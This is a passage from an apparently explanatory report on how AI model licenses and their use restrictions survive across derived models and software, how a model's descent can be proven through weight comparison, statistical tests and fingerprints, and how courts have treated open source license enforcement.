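Still, a ban on competing models is poorly suited to this danger, because it applies even to a student with excellent safeguards and lets the teacher's developer waive the rule for any company it chooses. A term aimed at safety could allow distillation if the student kept comparable protections, much as OpenRAIL-M requires a student to keep its use restrictions. A laboratory willing to use thousands of false accounts would probably ignore that term too.

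The companies also have a reason not to test their bans in court. They are being sued over their own scraping, and Henderson and Lemley think Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be better off if courts refused to enforce most contractual limits on collecting data. If OpenAI sued a distiller, a website could cite the decision against OpenAI if it won, and any other distiller could cite it if OpenAI lost.

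## How often restrictions survive in practice

Developers usually cannot see what people do with the models they have downloaded, but anyone can read the license label on a public copy. Since 2025, several research teams have compared the labels on large numbers of models, datasets and software projects to measure *license drift*, the loss or replacement of license terms as people pass their work on. Labels usually stay the same when someone turns one model into another, but restrictive labels rarely carry over to software that uses the model.

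### From one model to the next

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and compared the licenses of 320,065 parent-child pairs, such as a base model and its fine-tune. The two licenses differed in 14.98% of the pairs.

License changes from parent to child models mostly ran in one direction. The researchers ranked the twenty most common licenses so that as many changes as possible went from a higher license to a lower one, and 84% of all changes fitted the ranking. Google's Gemma terms came first, followed by two versions of Llama's license and two RAILs, all of which restrict use. When the child of a Gemma model had a different license, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict use. But not every restrictive license ranked above the permissive ones. BLOOM's license and a generic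 "openrail" label both ranked below MIT.

The 14.98% is an average over all licenses, most of which are permissive, so it doesn't measure how often models derived from a restricted model lose its restrictions.

Ajibode and colleagues traced whole lines of descent among 317,133 language models, as they stood in January 2025. They counted each distinct sequence of license labels, such as Llama 3 followed by Apache 2.0, once, however many models shared it. Of the 250 sequences, 87 (34.8%) contained an incompatible step. The share of lines of descent with such a step is much smaller, because most lines never change label. Apache 2.0 from top to bottom accounted for 59% of the lines, and at least 92% had the same label throughout, so at most 8% can contain an incompatible step.

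The most common reason for incompatibility was the loss of a ban on commercial use. Another 19.3% of the reasons were that a Llama or Gemma license had been replaced with an ordinary one, and 5.3% were that a RAIL had been replaced with a different license.

More than half of the models had no license label, so Ajibode and colleagues also used their classifier to guess the missing licenses from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of patterns to 419, of which 154 (36.8%) had an incompatible step. The classifier guessed the right license for about 74% of the test models, so wrong guesses probably created some of the new conflicts and may have hidden real ones. The researchers also kept only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, which leaves out any conflict that came from another parent.

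### From models to software

In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues gathered data on 1.6 million models and searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for Python programs that used the 9,112 models with more than twenty likes. They kept the 136,375 *repositories* (a repository is a project's collection of files) whose code loaded one of these models. They then scanned each repository's license and notice files and compared the licenses they found with the model's label.

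LicenseRec flagged violations in 35.5% of the 362,424 links for which the researchers could classify both licenses. In 84.9% of these violations, permissively licensed software used a model under a machine-learning license, a category that includes the RAILs and Llama's license. Only 0.4% of the links from models under machine-learning licenses led to a repository with a license in the same category.

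*Don't Trust the Label*, the July 2026 study, also covered training data. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that used the model. In 87,639 of the chains, all three had a known license. A machine-learning license on the dataset carried over to the model in 55.8% of cases, but one on the model carried over to the application in only 4.2%. In 77.9% of cases, the application had a permissive license instead. Of the 321 applications with a known license that used StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, 314 had dropped the model's license.

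The researchers call this *license laundering*. The term covers both replacing one category of license with another and adding a license further down the chain to work that had none declared. ImageNet, a large set of pictures for training vision models, has no declared license, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it do. Overall, 62.3% of the chains included something without a declared license. The labels can't show whether anyone meant to hide the original terms, although the word "laundering" suggests intent.

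The 52% conflict rate that Wang and colleagues found covers 68,778 chains starting from 12,180 repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's version of likes). Few of these conflicts involved behavioral use clauses. Between software and models, the most common conflict was unlicensed software using an Apache 2.0 model (23.5%), followed by MIT software using one (15.1%). The ten most common license pairs made up 87% of the conflicts at this step. Only one of those pairs, accounting for less than 1% of the conflicts, involved a behavioral use clause, so such clauses can account for at most about 14% of the conflicts between software and models.

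### Even permissive notices go missing

Permissive licenses require people to keep little more than the license text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked in February whether people do so. They searched models, datasets and applications labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, looking in the files where a license text would normally be.

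The full license text was missing for 95.8% of the 4,077 models and 96.5% of the 1,015 datasets. Large organizations did no better, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from the fifteen most-followed verified organizations in the sample had both the license text and a copyright notice. By contrast, 91.9% of the applications on GitHub included the text of their own license.

The researchers then followed 2,104 links to applications from the few models that had both the text and a notice. The model's copyright notice appeared in 5.75% of the applications.

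An owner who uploads a model without the license text does not break the license, because its duties fall on the recipients. But the recipients then have no text to pass on unless they find a copy elsewhere.

Developers who leave out behavioral use clauses may not object to them. Hardly anyone objects to MIT's notice requirement, yet the notice reached applications about as rarely (5.75%) as machine-learning licenses did (4.2%).

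### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Parent and child models with different licenses | 14.98% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | Distinct sequences of labels with an incompatible step | 34.8%, or 36.8% with guessed labels |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Links from models to software that break the researchers' rules | 35.5% |
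| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | Links from fully documented permissive models to software that keeps the notice | 5.75% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | Fully labeled chains that lose at least one license category | 37.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Chains with at least one conflict | 52% |

Three of the results are between 35% and 38%, but this is a coincidence, since they are shares of sequences, links and chains.

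Much of the remaining difference comes from the rules for what counts as a conflict. Wang and colleagues treat a duty as dropped if the downstream license doesn't mention it. They therefore count unlicensed software that uses an Apache 2.0 model as a conflict, even though its users get fewer rights than Apache 2.0 would give them. LicenseRec's rules are more lenient about permissive licenses.

Counting chains also gives popular models a lot of weight. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which measures how similar two sentences are, has 21 declared training datasets and 1,656 applications. It could produce up to 34,776 chains by itself, about 15% of the July 2026 sample. The sample also includes only models whose developers declare the training data, as they do for just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. The researchers don't know whether those developers handle licenses better or worse than others.

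An audit's results also depend on how it treats small projects. For the February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues excluded repositories with no stars, which removed 60% of those that used a model. Many of the excluded projects were probably experiments or coursework whose developers had given little thought to licensing.

The six studies are also not fully independent. Bram Adams and Ahmed Hassan of Queen's University in Canada co-wrote four of them, and three of those four use nearly the same method to link models to software.

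### A changed label is not a breach

A model's license label can change without anyone breaking a license. Ajibode and colleagues give Apache 2.0, then OpenRAIL, then CC BY-NC as an example of an incompatible sequence. But OpenRAIL allows new terms for a derivative, and a developer could label the model CC BY-NC while passing on OpenRAIL's use restrictions in a separate file. They also count a step from Apache 2.0 to GPLv3 as incompatible because it adds obligations, although both licenses allow it.

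Laufer and colleagues record only one license per model, although some models have several. If the page for DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama showed only "MIT", their comparison would count the Llama license as lost, even if the model's folder also contained that license.

The software figures have a bigger problem. Code that loads a model by name may not include the weights, in which case an MIT label on it would be accurate. A project that does include the weights could load them from its own folder, so Jewitt and colleagues' search for the model's name might miss it. The method therefore tends to find the software least likely to need to carry the model's license.

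The researchers' own data suggest that most programmers choose a license for their code without considering the model's license at all:

| License category | Share of all licenses found in repositories | Share of links where the software has the same category as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 6.3% | 25.3% |
| Machine-learning | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Only copyleft shows a strong link between a model's license and the license of the software that uses it. Software that uses a permissively licensed model is usually permissive too, but it is hardly more likely to be permissive than other software. Hardly any of the repositories use machine-learning licenses at all, which makes it hard to tell whether developers drop these licenses as often as they appear to.

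Jewitt and colleagues also found that 81.5% of repositories that use a proprietary service through an API have a permissive license. Few people would say these projects have removed OpenAI's terms, because the terms apply to whoever holds the account and the license covers only the code. A program that loads a model by name is in a similar position.

Still, some developers accept that their label was wrong. Developers confirmed 11 license conflicts to Wang and colleagues. Six involved MIT-licensed software that used a model under a RAIL or Llama 2's license, and the developers had already fixed four of them. Developers denied 9 other reports and had not answered 40. The answers are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since the researchers chose popular projects with problems that were easy to fix.

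Labels can also make restrictions seem to survive more often than they do. If someone fine-tunes a Qwen model and keeps the Apache 2.0 label, an audit counts the license as preserved, but Chae and colleagues found that Qwen's own model cards don't mention Alibaba's usage policy.

Finally, none of these studies observed a forbidden use. Their data would count a download of Stable Diffusion with its license intact as a success, even if the person who downloaded it used it to harass a neighbor. By contrast, someone who makes birthday cards with MIT-labeled software built on the same model is following its restrictions without knowing about them.

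### Whether the next user hears of the restrictions

The audits are much better evidence about whether users are told of the restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues scanned for several licenses in each repository, so they would normally have found a copy of the model's license next to the software's own, but they almost never did. People who read only the license files of these projects will not learn that the model's license forbids certain uses.

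People who run software that downloads a model may learn about the model's license if Hugging Face makes them accept it first, as it does for Llama 2. If a model has no such step, the program can download the weights without the user opening the model's page. The user then has no notice of the restrictions, even though the programmer may have complied with every license. This weakens any contract claim against the user.

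For online services, the restrictions belong in the terms of service, which these researchers did not examine. If the company with the assistant for tenants published its code under MIT, it could count as having dropped the license even if it had copied Google's whole list of restrictions into its terms.

The evidence is more worrying for fine-tuned models, because whoever publishes one is distributing the original developer's weights. An MIT label on a full fine-tune of an older Gemma model is a reason to suspect a breach, but confirming it requires checking the files. The model card could correct a misleading label, but Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically.

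### Why the terms get lost

The researchers suggest several causes but did not test them. Laufer and colleagues think developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear being sued. Jewitt and colleagues mention convenience, limited knowledge of licensing, platform defaults and the habits of the open source community. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues add that programmers may not realize that using a model can create a derivative work, or may assume that their own license overrides the model's. Others may find terms they can't satisfy and choose a permissive label instead.

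Website design probably matters too. On GitHub, a license is conventionally a file in the project's main folder, so every copy of the project includes it. On Hugging Face, people usually declare a license in the model card. Jewitt and colleagues found that 93.4% of the models in their sample had no separate license file, and they think the platform's emphasis on labels helps explain this. That emphasis would also explain why famous companies leave out the text of licenses they chose themselves.

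License-checking tools may also affect whether restrictions survive. In the July 2026 study, copyleft licenses carried over from models to applications in 39.0% of cases, compared with 4.2% for machine-learning licenses. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap to decades of software that checks for copyleft, while behavioral use clauses have no comparable tools. But people who like the GPL may prefer it for both models and code, which would produce the same pattern without any checking.

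Wang and colleagues provide the best direct evidence of what developers pay attention to, based on a sample of license discussions they read. Of the 337 discussions in software projects, most were requests to add or change a license, and 6 were about whether the project's license was compatible with a model's. Questions about what the license allowed made up 21.1% of discussions on the models' own pages, compared with 3.6% in software projects. Half of all license discussions on the models' pages were still open when the researchers collected them.

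## Proving where a model came from and how it is used

A license label can be wrong without anyone having broken a license, so a licensor who wants to enforce a license needs better evidence than a wrong label. They have to show that the suspect's model descends from theirs and, if the complaint is about misuse, what the suspect did with it. Researchers have built good tests for descent but almost none for use.

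The tests for descent differ mainly in what the licensor has to get hold of.

| Evidence | What the licensor examines | Access needed | Preparation before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | How closely two models' weights match | Both sets of weights | None |
| Independence test | Whether the match could be chance | Both sets of weights | None |
| Behavioral fingerprint | How the suspect model responds to chosen text | Queries | Varies from none to a planted response |
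| Output watermark | A hidden pattern in generated text | The text | Software that adds the pattern |

When a hobbyist publishes a merge of two Gemma models, the weights are public, so Google could compare them with its own. The company with the assistant for tenants keeps its weights on a server, so Google could only ask the assistant questions.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Models that start training from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn to do the same things, while a fine-tune's weights stay close to its parent's. The simplest test lines up the two models' weights, a and b, and calculates their *cosine similarity*:

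cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is usually close to 1 for a parent and its fine-tune, and close to 0 for unrelated models. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) tried it on a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B. The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Their tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from the same positions in each model, then combines the similarity between the samples with three other measurements into a probability. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above. They tested it on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, including fine-tunes, models with long further training and a chain of merges. The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 and reported no matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

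A test with a false-positive rate of 2.8% would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 107 unrelated pairs, so a perfect result on that many pairs doesn't show that the rate is zero. This uncertainty matters more to a licensor who scans all of Hugging Face than to one who already suspects a particular model. At an error rate of 0.1%, a scan would wrongly flag a thousand of every million unrelated models.

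Because a merge is a weighted sum, the tool can also estimate each parent's share. The developer of Monarch-7B published the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. With errors of that size, it could not distinguish a parent with a 1% share from one with no share. It also needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the tool assigned a 44% share to a grandparent.

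Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, makes the model's origin harder to detect. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the cosine measure showed almost no similarity between Llama 2 and its pruned versions. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares models of different sizes by describing each layer through its effect on the tokens the two models share, then measuring the angle between the two sets of layers. Unrelated models are almost at right angles (1.571 radians), while an equal merge of two Qwen models was about 0.14 radians from each parent.

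On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, Spanner identified 96.7% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, which allows no false positives among only 90 unrelated pairs. At the same rate, five other methods identified between 30% and 100%. Spanner missed two pairs, one of which was probably mislabeled in the benchmark, since the model's own page names a different parent. The other was Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model and then distilling at length. That pair scored 1.565, as unrelated models would.

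### Whether the match could be chance

A similarity score doesn't tell a court how often unrelated models would score as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate that directly. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, and the random numbers at the start of training largely determine which unit ends up doing what. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in the same positions:

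r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If the second model is a fine-tune of the first, each unit pairs with the unit in the same position, so every d is 0 and r is 1. If the models are independent, the pairing is random. In a layer with four units, for example, units 1, 2, 3 and 4 might pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, which gives Σd² = 10 and r = 0.

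Statisticians know how r behaves for random shuffles, so the test gives an exact *p-value*, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were independent. The licensor can therefore choose the false-positive rate. If it makes an accusation only when the p-value is below 0.001, it will wrongly accuse the developers of, on average, one in a thousand independent models.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. For descendants of Llama 2, the p-values were around 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could represent. One of those descendants, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. A second version of the test handles different architectures and deliberate disguise, but without the exact guarantee. It identified the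 layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the 1B model. Spanner missed that relationship, so a negative result from one method is weak evidence that a model wasn't derived from another.

A positive result on these tests shows that two models are related but not which came first, though release dates will often settle that. The tests also find a relationship between two fine-tunes of the same base, even if neither contains anything from the other. If the developer of the cooking model in the earlier example claimed that another Llama fine-tune was copied from it, a tiny p-value might only reflect the Llama weights the two models share. To show copying, the developer would have to find the cooking model's own changes to those weights in the other model.

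Weight tests classify distilled students as independent models, because students contain none of the teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested this on small language models. Its score separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from distilled and independently trained models without error, though only three of the 45 pairs involved a student. Weight tests are therefore well suited to a copyright claim, but they cannot show that someone broke a license's terms on distillation.

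### Asking the suspect model questions

When the weights are on somebody else's server, the licensor can compare the model's outputs with those of its own model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and checks whether they agree more often than the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. Such comparisons are difficult because models can be alike without being related. Zhu and colleagues found that the original Llama's outputs were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though CodeLlama is a descendant of Llama 2 and Meta had trained the original Llama separately.

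*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. A developer who shuffled the data and recorded the order can therefore test whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later passages. An independently trained model's probabilities should not correlate with that order, even if it was trained on the same texts, so this test also gives exact p-values.

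The researchers tried the test on more than 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, including some that average several fine-tunes. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Because the effect is tiny, the test needs 100,000 tokens of text for the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. It can work with a service that returns only text, without probabilities. The results also suggest that a well-known research model was trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation.

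Google could in principle run this test on the assistant for tenants. But an outside expert could check the result only with access to some of Google's training data, which developers are reluctant to disclose, partly because of copyright suits. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A low p-value shows only that the suspect model is not independent of Google's training run. A student model that learned from Gemma's answers is not strictly independent of that run, so the test alone could not prove that anyone copied weights.

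A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret response to an unusual prompt. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests planted fingerprints after fine-tuning, pruning and merging. Several older designs worked much less well when the fingerprinted model made up a smaller share of the merged model. This method doesn't help with models already in circulation.

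*Output watermarks* mark the text instead of the model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "greenlist" and a "redlist" and the software slightly favors green tokens. Suppose half the tokens are green at each step. Unwatermarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly carries the mark. This method suits a hosted service, which controls the software that picks each token. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs their own software and can leave the watermark out, so Kuditipudi and colleagues exclude this kind of watermark from their comparison.

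### The Pangu dispute

Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025. Four days later, Yoon and colleagues, under the name HonestAGI, accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected *upcycling*, which copies an ordinary model's layers and trains further to produce a larger model with many specialized parts.

Their method measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices (the parts that relate words to one another), then compares how this spread changes from layer to layer in the two models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they examined were between 0.3 and 0.7. A Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one also kept its parent's pattern. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and it is unclear how much of that came from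 shared weights rather than similar training. Twelve models are also too few to show how often a correlation of 0.927 would occur by chance.

The accusers' second piece of evidence, according to zhangxinyue (2025), was that Huawei's code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not that it copied the model's weights, and permissive licenses require such notices to be kept. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had referenced other open source code in line with the relevant standards. Huawei also said that it had developed and trained the model independently and had not continued training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

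Nothing settled the matter. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Writing a year later, Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party had been able to repeat the analysis. The exact test from Zhu and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires two models with the same architecture, and these two have different ones. The test had worked well on Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, linking it to Llama 2 with a p-value as low as the software could represent.

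Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions, so even proof that Huawei had copied the model would not have shown a breach of one. The dispute was about whether Huawei had been honest about its work.

### Declared parents and bills of materials

Reading what developers write about their models takes less effort. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent, and Ritch found several models whose listed parent may be wrong.

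The classifier that Ajibode and colleagues used to fill such gaps relies partly on *configuration files*, which list settings that common software needs to load a model, such as the number of layers. Fine-tuning and quantization tend to add or remove particular settings, which helps the classifier predict how a model was made. The files sometimes contain more direct clues, such as the one for a chatbot named rockchatbot, which still gives "microsoft/DialoGPT-small" as the model's name or path.

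The researchers want to use such guesses to help create *AI bills of materials*, which list a model's components with their origins and licenses, like the lists software companies keep for their products. Uploading a model could trigger a draft for the developer to correct. A bill of materials would help an honest company notice that a license requires it to include a pass-through clause, but it is poor evidence against a dishonest company, which can leave out a parent model. Maps of declared links have the same weakness, and the one by Han and colleagues also does not cover distillation.

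The classifier's guesses can suggest which models to examine, but they don't justify accusing a developer. A declaration is much stronger evidence when it goes against the developer's interest. If a model's page lists it as a fine-tune of Gemma but labels the license as MIT, Google has little need for a statistical test to show where the model came from. If the page doesn't give the model's origin, comparing weights can be inexpensive. Ritch estimates that comparing a thousand models of 8 billion weights with one another would cost $30 in computing, not counting the time to download them.

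### Seeing what people do with a model

None of this shows what anyone used a model for. People can run an open-weight model without sending anything back to the developer. Google may know who accepted its terms and how often people downloaded Gemma, but not whether someone is using a particular copy to write threats. By contrast, a developer that hosts its model receives every request, which is how Anthropic could trace distillation campaigns to particular laboratories.

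The company with the assistant for tenants can see its tenants' questions, but Google can't. The pass-through clause requires the company to impose the restrictions on its users, but not to report on what those users do.

McDuff and colleagues, who support behavioral use clauses, write that tools for tracking adherence to them are "severely lacking". Open source projects rely on automated scanning, manual review and community reports. A scanner can find a RAIL-licensed model in a product, but it will often miss how the product uses it. Large companies may have the resources to investigate, but a university group that releases a model usually does not. The researchers suggest public channels for complaints and hope that better tools can be built on fingerprints and watermarks. They warn that without such tools, people may become cynical about the licenses.

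The paper does not discuss how these tools would affect users' privacy. To learn whether someone is using a model for harassment, a licensor would have to read prompts and outputs, or have software read them. The tenants' questions may mention debts, illnesses or immigration status. Many people run a model on their own computer so that nobody else sees such information, and monitoring them to enforce a license that forbids surveillance would be inconsistent.

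Automated monitoring would also expose the conversations of mostly innocent people. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 breaks the terms, and a detector catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 99 that break the terms and 9,999 that don't, and somebody would have to read them all to tell which are which.

Even complete logs might not be enough to prove that someone used a model for a prohibited purpose. A request to describe the people in a photograph looks the same whether it comes from a picture archive or from a firm tracking someone through a city. Often the only evidence of the purpose is outside the model, in a sales brochure, a contract or a victim's account.

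A victim who has kept threatening messages still has to connect them to a model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two ways to do this from text alone, without queries. The method that needs less computation compares the text with the developer's training data, and it took more than a million tokens to reach a typical p-value of 0.025. The other retrains the last part of the model several times on reshuffled data. In a limited test with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of about 0.001, but the p-value was 0.06 or higher in a quarter of the trials. Neither method identifies the person who ran the model.

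## Who has enforced such terms, and with what result

Open source developers have taken license violations to court since the early 2000s and have won several cases. The disputes in the table concern source code, notices or commercial limits. None concerns a harmful use, which is much harder to prove than a missing source file.

| Case | Term | Legal claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welte v. Sitecom (Germany) | Supply the source code and the GPL's text | Copyright | Injunction, 2004 |
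| Artifex v. Hancom (US) | Release the source code or buy a commercial license | Copyright and contract | Private settlement, 2017 |
| Entr'ouvert v. Orange (France) | Comply with the GPL when passing on a larger program | Copyright | Damages, 2024 |
| Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio (US) | Supply the source code | Contract, brought by a customer | Trial planned for late 2026 |
| Neo4j v. PureThink (US) | No commercial resale or paid support | Mainly trademark and false advertising | Injunction and damages, then an appeal |

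### Owners who sued over source code

Harald Welte wrote part of the firewall software in Linux. Sitecom sold a wireless router that contained it but gave buyers neither the source code nor the text of the GPL. In May 2004, a Munich court upheld Welte's injunction, which barred Sitecom from distributing the software until it complied. Version 2 of the GPL automatically ends the permission of anyone who breaks its terms, so Sitecom was copying the software without permission. Arguing that the GPL was invalid would not have helped, because Sitecom had no other permission to copy it.

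A Milan court took a similar view of the old BSD license, which has an advertising clause. According to Jewitt and colleagues, the court held that a company that breaks the terms loses the license retroactively, so its commercial distribution becomes infringement. Google and Meta can also end a user's license after a breach, so they could make an argument similar to Welte's, but only if courts decide that copyright protects weights.

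Artifex sells Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, and also offers it free under the GPL. Hancom, a South Korean company, built Ghostscript into its word processor without releasing its own source code or paying. In 2017, a federal judge in California let Artifex pursue copyright and contract claims. Hancom had said publicly that it used Ghostscript under the GPL, which helped Artifex argue that the two had a contract. The judge also accepted that the price of a commercial license could measure Artifex's loss. The companies settled later that year on confidential terms.

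A developer who gives a model away and sells no exemption from its restrictions has no price on which to base a damages claim. Meta could calculate what a large company should have paid for a commercial license to its Muse model, but it would struggle to calculate what it lost when someone used Llama to harass a neighbor.

The French case took much longer, over a decade. Entr'ouvert, a small software cooperative, wrote a login library called Lasso and offered it under the GPL or a paid license. The telecom company Orange built Lasso into a system for a government website, and Entr'ouvert sued in 2011. Nobody doubted that Entr'ouvert owned the code, but the lower courts held that it could not sue for infringement because the parties had a contract. France's highest civil court overturned that in 2022, and two years later the Paris Court of Appeal found infringement and awarded Entr'ouvert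 more than half a million euros.

### A customer who wants the source code

The plaintiff in the Vizio case is suing as a customer. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained software licensed under version 2 of the GPL, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. It asked for the source code and considered Vizio's responses inadequate. The trade site PPC Land counts six failed submissions. The nonprofit sued in October 2021.

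In its lawsuit against Vizio, Software Freedom Conservancy argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers who wrote the software, and that anyone who buys one of the televisions is a third-party beneficiary with a right to the source code. The group's *Current Status of Vizio Case* describes the remedy it wants as "specific performance", in this case an order to hand over the complete source code. The group is not asking for money.

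Vizio replied that copyright law preempts the claim. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, finding that the claim included an "extra element" outside copyright. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the state court also rejected the argument in December 2023. A developer could cite these decisions in support of a contract claim over a model license, since a duty to attach a ban on surveillance also goes beyond copyright law. But both are trial-court decisions and don't bind other courts.

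Vizio won on a narrower question, whether the GPL obliges it to help owners put modified software back on a television with everything still working. Software Freedom Conservancy relied on the license's definition of source code, which includes the scripts that control "compilation and installation". In Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), the judge reasoned that people must be able to obtain the code, change it and use it in other programs, but that the drafters could easily have said so if they had also wanted it to run on the original television. According to Baker Botts, Software Freedom Conservancy calls the ruling irrelevant because it says it never claimed that a modified television must keep working. The group still maintains that owners are entitled to the installation scripts.

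In February 2026, the judge left the main question, whether a customer can enforce the GPL, for trial. The parties dispute the evidence about what the license was meant to do. The nonprofit also argues that a menu on the television offered the source code and that one of its employees accepted the offer by requesting the code through customer support. The parties disagree about who made that request and when. The trial was due to start in August, but Software Freedom Conservancy now says it will start in late 2026.

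A win for the nonprofit would somewhat help people harmed by a misused model. Mitchell had asked whether the target of harassment could sue under OpenRAIL-M. The GPL is a better basis for an outsider's claim because it gives recipients something definite and even mentions a written offer of the code to "any third party", while OpenRAIL-M promises nothing to the target of harassment. The December ruling also weighs against reading unwritten duties into a license. If another court took the same approach to OpenRAIL-M, it would probably not require a company that passes on a model to police its users.

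### Whether a recipient may remove an added restriction

Neo4j used to offer the Enterprise edition of its database under the Affero GPL (AGPL), version 3. In May 2018, it released a new version of the software under the AGPL with an extra term, the Commons Clause. The combination barred people who had not paid from reselling the software commercially and offering some support services (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, removed the Commons Clause, distributed the software under the plain AGPL and called it free and open source.

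Suhy relied on section 7 of the AGPL, which, like section 7 of GPL version 3, lets recipients remove a "further restriction". The court held that this provision did not apply. In a passage quoted in Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, it reasoned that "you" in the AGPL means the licensee. The license therefore stops licensees from adding restrictions, but Neo4j owned the software and could license it on any terms.

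*An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink* (Kühn, 2022) argues that the court misread the clause that permits removing added restrictions. Kühn helped draft the license and recalls that the drafters wrote the clause for exactly this situation, in which an original owner attaches a restriction to the GPL while benefiting from its good name. The Free Software Foundation explained the clause the same way at the time. Neo4j could have copied whatever parts of the AGPL it wanted into a new license under a different name, but it kept the whole text, including the permission to remove restrictions.

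Kühn has the better reading of the removal clause. The right to remove a term depends on what the recipient received, and the clause doesn't mention who added the term. The court's point about "you" only explains who may not add restrictions. Owners may choose their own terms, but the terms Neo4j chose included the removal right.

So far, the courts have sided with Neo4j. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit issued a non-precedential decision that left in place a preliminary injunction barring Suhy from describing the stripped version as free and open source. The trial court later awarded Neo4j nearly $600,000. By January 2025, the case was back before the Ninth Circuit, where the Software Freedom Conservancy filed a brief defending the right to remove restrictions (Software Freedom Conservancy, *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7*, 2025).

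The case qualifies the rule that recipients may remove a behavioral use clause from material under version 3 of the GPL. Suppose a developer owns everything in a model and releases it under that license with an added ban on surveillance. Anyone who downloads the model may delete the ban under Kühn's reading, but not under the court's. The GPL and a RAIL still conflict in a merged model under either reading, because whoever merges the two is a licensee. The dispute does not affect a model under a RAIL alone, because the RAIL has no removal clause.

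### What AI developers have done

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley found no enforcement by AI developers beyond the suspension of some accounts. None of the prominent disputes since then has involved a developer suing to enforce its terms. Companies nevertheless cite the terms as a safeguard. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether open models could harm people's rights in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta mentioned its guides to responsible use and the list of forbidden uses for Llama 2.

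Meta has tried to enforce its terms outside court. In February 2023, it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, and GitHub removed a program that downloaded the leaked weights.

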